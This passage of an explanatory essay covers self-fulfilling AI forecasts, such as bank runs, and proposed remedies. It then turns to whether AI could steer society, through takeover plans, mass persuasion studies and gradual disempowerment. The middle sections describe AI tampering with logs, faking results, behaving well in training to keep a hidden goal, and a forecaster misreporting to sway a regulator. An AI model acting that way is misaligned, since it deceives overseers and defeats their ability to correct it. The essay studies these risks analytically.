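Developers can test for this tendency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first case, it may be favouring forecasts that are easy to fulfil.

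### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which removes the reward for influencing people:

1. The system makes a forecast, and nobody sees it yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast permanently, say in one case out of 100.
3. If the draw hides the forecast, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores it.
4. Otherwise, the system gets no score, and people read the forecast.

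The system is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by causing a bank run. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the system's reward.

The design is hard to use in practice. With one forecast in 100 hidden, the system can learn from only 100 of every 10,000 questions. Officials have to act on those 100 without the forecast, and they can't ask another AI system instead, because the first system would then start predicting the effects of the second one's answer. The automatic scoring also has to be secure, and it works only for questions with a measurable answer.

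The published forecasts can be badly wrong as well. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody read its forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have earned 6 if its forecast went unread, the network forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

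For warnings, this kind of error is acceptable or even welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves, as epidemic forecasts can. But if a bank has a 65% risk of failing when nobody publishes a forecast, a counterfactual oracle will forecast 65%, and publishing that figure will make a run more likely, even though the oracle has no incentive to cause one.

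A simpler version is to show people every forecast, but ask the system what would happen if it made none. Nobody could then check the answer, because people would have read every forecast before its outcome was known. A more basic objection to both versions is that once people have read the answer, they are no longer in the situation it describes (Heitzig, 2026, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*).

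Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. That makes it harder for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but it wouldn't help the bank, since either "it will fail" or "it will survive" could make itself true.

### Separating the forecaster from the decision-maker

If a forecast changes the outcome only through an official's decision, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each possible decision. None of these forecasts has to account for its own influence on the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast always exists under this condition. With forecasts about a bank, the condition fails if depositors can read them too, so the regulator would have to keep them confidential, and the public would lose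 the warning.

Rewarding accuracy also creates a new problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action gets scored. Suppose a bank has a 40% risk of failure if the regulator attempts a rescue, and a 95% risk if the regulator does nothing. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, the regulator attempts the rescue and the expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that the bank has a 99% risk of failure even with a rescue, the regulator does nothing. The expected score is then 0.0475, and nobody finds out that the forecast for the rescue was false.

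One solution is for the regulator to sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. That means occasionally letting a bank fail when a rescue might have saved it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes competition instead. Two forecasters advise the regulator, and each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. If both give the same honest forecasts, the difference is zero whatever the regulator does, so neither gains by pushing for the more predictable option. In a small simulated environment, training forecasters this way made their forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned. The method depends on the forecasters really competing, which is harder to ensure if they are copies of one model.

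Boeken and colleagues also suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, without the part that rewards certainty. One way to do this is to give two similar banks the same forecast p and multiply the two errors:

(p − y₁) × (p − y₂)

Here y is 1 if a bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the banks fail independently, each with an actual risk of q, the product averages (p − q)². The honest forecasts of 30%, 60% and 98% then all have an expected score of zero, and announcing certainty is slightly worse. This method could work for thousands of pupils or patients, but it suits banks poorly because there are few of them and runs spread from one to another.

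### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the tendency from arising. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version. The system's training data separate established facts from claims that somebody made, so that it treats human goals and lies as things to explain rather than imitate. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a forecast for what happens after its release. Developers also may not choose between versions by their accuracy in use, which rules out the company's choice of the alarming bank model.

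The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing each forecast. For the bank, it would show that forecasts of 30%, 60% and 98% would each come true if published. A separate program then chooses which one to publish, using written rules that outsiders can inspect. One such rule might be to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would presumably be 30%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but have not measured them. The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it may not cover a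 bank run, which a single forecast could cause.

Adopting the proposal would also require training a new system, because the predictor can't start from an existing language model. The method for separating facts from claims is so far only a list of requirements. The safety argument doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or several predictors that influence each other.

Above all, somebody still has to write the rule that chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig would avoid that choice by publishing a range. If depositors' fear rises steadily with the forecast, and their reaction to a range always falls between their reactions to its lowest and highest figures, the range runs between the risk without any forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated forecasting would reach from there. A bank whose risk without a forecast is 40% would get "30% to 40%", and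 one whose risk is 65% would get "65% to 98%".

Calculating these ranges requires knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. The neutral rule also doesn't help the second bank, which a forecast of 30% might have saved. Publishing 30% would be just as accurate, but whoever wrote a rule to do so would be steering the depositors.

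## Whether AI could manipulate or steer a society

A single published forecast can steer people, as when it causes a bank run. Many people fear that an AI system, or whoever controls one, could go further and steer a whole society towards a goal its members never chose. This fear predates today's language models. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing (2015) warned that governments and companies might use personal data to run society from the top down. Helbing wrote that commercial predictions of individual behaviour seemed to be right more than 90% of the time, and that many people expected this to make society's future predictable and controllable.

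The 90% figure means little without a base rate. Helbing doubted that better data would make society's future predictable. Models trained on past data usually fail at the tipping points where a society changes course, which are what a ruler would most want to foresee.

How much protection this gives depends on how the steering would work. Four threats often get lumped together, although they need very different amounts of foresight:

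| Threat | Example | What someone has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Long secret plan | A remark to one official starts a chain of events that puts an AI in control years later | Many people's reactions, each depending on the one before |
| Mass persuasion | Chatbots argue for one party with millions of voters | The average effect of a message |
| Continual adjustment | A platform changes what people see every day until they behave as its owner wants | The response to the next small change |
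| Gradual transfer of decisions | Firms and ministries hand over one task after another because AI does it better | Nothing |

### The case that unpredictability protects people

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Heninger and Johnson, dismisses stories in which an AI carries out a secret plan through a chain of events that no human could follow. In the classic version, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and the chain ends with factories that can kill everyone. Somewhere along the chain, the outcome will depend on a chaotic process that no amount of intelligence could predict.

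A plan that depends on a long chain of reactions is fragile even without chaos. If it needs 20 people to react as expected, and the AI is 90% sure of each of them, all 20 will do so only 12% of the time.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more generally that superior intelligence gives less advantage the further ahead a plan extends, because forecasts become less accurate over longer periods until the most sophisticated method does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can check soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge or writing software, and to have much less of an edge in running a company or a country.

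Barak and Edelman compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one that uses AI for everything. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive would instead follow a strategy that pays off only if everyone sticks to it for years. It could justify the strategy only by listing an enormous number of moves and countermoves, as a chess program would to justify sacrificing its queen. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such plans work outside games.

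Barak and Edelman think an AI takeover requires two things. A powerful AI with long-term goals must exist, and AIs with such goals must be far more useful in several key fields than AIs without them. Without that advantage, people could defend themselves with short-term AI, for example by using it to write software that hackers can't break into. Barak and Edelman accept the first condition for the sake of argument and doubt the second.

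Some of their evidence is weak. They cite Swedish men's average scores on army entrance tests, where doctors were about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They take this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. But as AI Impacts points out, companies may also select leaders for qualities such as charisma, which would lower the leaders' average score even if intelligence were just as useful. In the same data, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored much higher than heads of companies with 10 to 24 (0.4), so intelligence may well help leaders too. A comparison among humans also can't show how a system far more intelligent than any of them would do.

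Their argument about training has held up better, though only in part. Reinforcement learning gives a system very little to learn from if the reward comes only at the end of a long task. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of attempts at a 50-step task earn any reward. In 2022 the method had worked mainly in games. Developers have since made it a standard part of training language models and now use it on much longer tasks. But nobody can rerun events in a country thousands of times, the way a chess program can replay a position.

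### Short-term skills and flexible plans

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, agreed that short, well-defined tasks suit AI best. He disagreed that this makes people safe, because training for short-term results can produce a system with long-term goals:

1. A company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for good results in the first hours after release.
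2. Some versions of the AI get good results by tampering with the logs or faking users' reports.
3. The company discovers this months later and trains the AI not to do it.
4. The training favours versions that never tamper, but it equally favours versions that tamper only in ways nobody will ever discover. Versions of the latter kind now care about what happens months later, although the company only wanted good software.

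Christiano also described a second route, in which an AI that already had a long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training so that the training would not change its goal. Short-term AI might then be a poor defence, because the systems protecting people could have hidden long-term goals too.

Companies would have a reason to prevent AI systems from faking results, since faked results cost them money whether they come from an employee or an AI. They will probably act if the damage appears soon and falls on them, but they may settle for a fix that only hides the damage if it appears late or falls on everyone else, as with pollution. To fake results, an AI needs to understand the company's checks, which is much easier than predicting society ten years ahead.

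Another reply is that a capable planner would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable details. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can predict that they will lose without predicting the moves. Someone seeking power could likewise collect things that are useful in almost any future, such as money, allies and access to computers, and decide later how to use them.

Flexible plans can also survive mistakes. If the 20-step plan allows three independent attempts at each step, its chance of success rises from 12% to 98%. If the plan must also stay secret, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of exposing and ending it, the chance of success falls to 64%. Unpredictability is therefore most dangerous to a plan that must stay secret and can't recover from a failed step.

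AI Impacts accepts much of this. It thinks people with narrow AI probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Other critics argue that if chaos made long-term plans useless, people couldn't have gone to the moon. Chaos limits some skills, but it doesn't show that humans are already near the limit in politics or war, because nobody knows how much predictable structure people have yet to find.

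### Predicting and controlling

A planner who can intervene along the way doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose a planner wants to keep something on a fixed course, and any deviation grows fivefold with each step, as in the simplified pinball machine. The planner can measure the deviation to within one millimetre.

If the planner can't intervene after the start, an initial error of one millimetre that grows fivefold at each step reaches about 244 kilometres after twelve steps, because 5¹² is about 244 million. If the planner measures and corrects the course to within one millimetre at every step, the error grows to at most five millimetres before the next correction, however many steps there are.

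The system is equally chaotic in both cases, and nobody could predict the path it would take without correction. Good pinball players correct the ball's path by reacting quickly, and they keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control even the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust what they do every day as new uncertainties grew.

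Correction works only if the planner learns of deviations in time. The deviation can reach 25 millimetres if each measurement is one step old, and 125 millimetres if it is two steps old.

The planner also needs enough influence. Leaving aside measurement error, each step works like this:

new deviation = 5 × (old deviation − correction)

Suppose the planner can correct a deviation by at most 10 millimetres at each step, and whatever remains then grows fivefold. A deviation of 12 millimetres shrinks to 10 and then to zero. A deviation of 13 grows to 15, then 25, then 75, even with the largest correction each time. The threshold is 12.5 millimetres, where the largest correction only keeps the deviation constant, because 5 × (12.5 − 10) = 12.5.

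Finally, the planner must not have an equally capable opponent. An opponent who pushes just as hard in the other direction cancels every correction, so deviations grow fivefold again. A weaker opponent who can push by 6 millimetres leaves the planner with a net correction of 4, which lowers the point of no return from 12.5 millimetres to 5.

Nobody has measured how fast deviations grow in a society, so the factor of five is only an illustration. But the same requirements suggest where steering is most likely to work. A video platform sees within seconds how people respond and can immediately change what it shows them. A government that wants more births waits years for results and has little influence over them. A party in a democracy faces rivals who work against it, whereas a dictator who controls the media may not. AI could help with observation by reading millions of messages a day, and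 with influence if it can change people's minds.

### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. The researchers instructed the models to argue for the statement, and a control group had no such conversation.

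The average effect was about 9 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 |
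| A second model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person hardly made them more persuasive, even when the researchers trained models on people's politics, demographic details and reasons for their views. Individuals are hard to predict, but this doesn't protect them from manipulation if a persuader can do almost as well by giving everyone the same arguments.

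The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, so it only had to predict the effect of one reply at a time. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o many times its size. Groups with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the large companies' safeguards.

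As the models became more persuasive, their claims tended to become less accurate. A fact-checking model, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when they told the later version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

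*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed a statement beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

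The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made its messages as short and slow as a debater's. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. AI therefore seems to win because it produces more arguments, and there is no sign that it understands its listeners better. The listeners were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

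These experiments suggest that an AI can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in written conversation, without simulating anyone's brain. That counts against Barak and Edelman's doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, which they illustrated with trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. It also suggests that the best human persuaders are still below the ceiling on persuasion. AI Impacts thought this ceiling might be fairly low, partly because nobody can simulate a particular brain and test messages on it. But the AI was far from controlling people's minds, since the average shift was 13 points out of 100.

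### From survey answers to elections and regimes

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2026 experiments five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing people's opinions is also different from changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for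 getting signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link between the effects on opinions and on signatures.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This would still help a campaign, because an election can depend on which side's supporters turn out. But signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody knows whether AI would have a similar effect on voting, or on anything risky such as joining a protest. In a separate test with charity donations, AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did, but its effect on new donations about four and a half months later was too small to detect.

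The participants were also paid to take part, whereas most voters wouldn't choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a party's chatbot. Suppose that 2% of voters do, and that one in ten of them switches to the party. The party then gains 0.2% of the vote. One in ten is a generous assumption, because a 10-point rise in agreement with a statement might not change any votes. If only a seventh of the effect lasts until election day, the gain falls to about 0.03%. Rival parties can also use chatbots, which may cancel out the remaining gain.

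A gain of 0.2% just before polling day would still have been enough to change the result in Michigan in 2016. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and it changed one vote in a hundred among them, that would be 0.3% of the vote, and the company running it could try again every week. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is untested. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build these systems could gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Labelling messages as AI-generated probably won't help much, as earlier research found that labels didn't make them less persuasive.

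Changing a regime is harder still. The police and army can keep an unpopular government in power for years by obeying it, or bring down even a popular one in a day by refusing to. The outcome depends on how a fairly small number of people behave in a crisis, when each of them is watching the others, and no survey experiment measures that.

### Gradual disempowerment

An AI might come to run much of society without persuading or outwitting anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore have to make things that people want, and governments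 that depend on income taxes have to keep their citizens productive.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this second source of influence weakens. Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense for whoever makes it. Suppose a firm earns 5% more by letting AI set its prices without human approval. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. Once they all have, the firm no longer has an advantage, and people no longer approve prices at any of these firms. Companies that gain from such changes can spend their profits lobbying for more, and a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their future in this way, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system seeks power.

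Limits on prediction can't prevent this outcome, because nobody has to plan it. Even the future that Barak and Edelman hope for could lead to this outcome. They expect people to keep setting strategy while AI takes over tasks with short horizons. But most decisions in an economy, such as whom to hire or which supplier to use, have short horizons. If AI makes nearly all of them, the strategy people set may no longer have much effect on what happens.

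A commenter on the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* questioned its argument, asking how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why, if people were starving, no politician would win an election by promising to stop the process. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the scenario as about ten times less likely than a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI's goals match people's, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

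In a discussion of the paper *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors argued that loyal AI might not be enough. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, and each has a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might use their greater skill to make threats and binding commitments that rule out any deal. The disagreement is about whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together, and the author wasn't certain of the answer.

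Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. They include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, such as people organising against their loss of influence. Historically, people have often fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. However, voters can resist only while they still have influence, so the objection is strongest for the early stages.

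Resistance isn't necessarily reassuring either. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before it arrives. As in a bank run, these expectations can have serious consequences even if they are wrong. If two governments each expect the other to gain a decisive advantage from AI, either might attack first to prevent it.

### When steering fails

The limits on prediction make a long secret plan that can't adapt very unlikely to succeed. They give little protection against mass persuasion, which relies on average effects across many people, and none against a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems. Steering a society by continual adjustment is possible where feedback is fast, influence is strong and opponents are weak. Someone may also try it where these conditions don't hold, and unpredictability then makes the attempt more dangerous.

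Late corrections can do more damage than no corrections. Suppose the price of bread is 10% above a government's target and would stay there if left alone. An AI system adjusts the price every month, but its data are a month old, so it changes the price by one and a half times the previous month's deviation, in the opposite direction. The deviations from the target are then 10%, 10%, −5%, −20%, −12.5%, 17.5% and 36%. Each correction would have been roughly right a month earlier. The system's owners might see the growing swings as a reason to intervene more strongly, which would make the swings worse.

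A failed propaganda campaign can also do harm. If a chatbot makes 22 claims to each of a million people and 30% of the claims are wrong, it spreads 6.6 million false claims, even if it doesn't change the result of an election.

A ruler who can't predict people may try to make them more predictable. AI Impacts points out that anyone who designs or plans something has a reason to remove chaos from it, and cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned cities, farms and societies tend to be simpler than those that grow by themselves. A government that failed to steer its citizens with AI might turn to curfews, censorship and informers, which need much less foresight than subtle manipulation.
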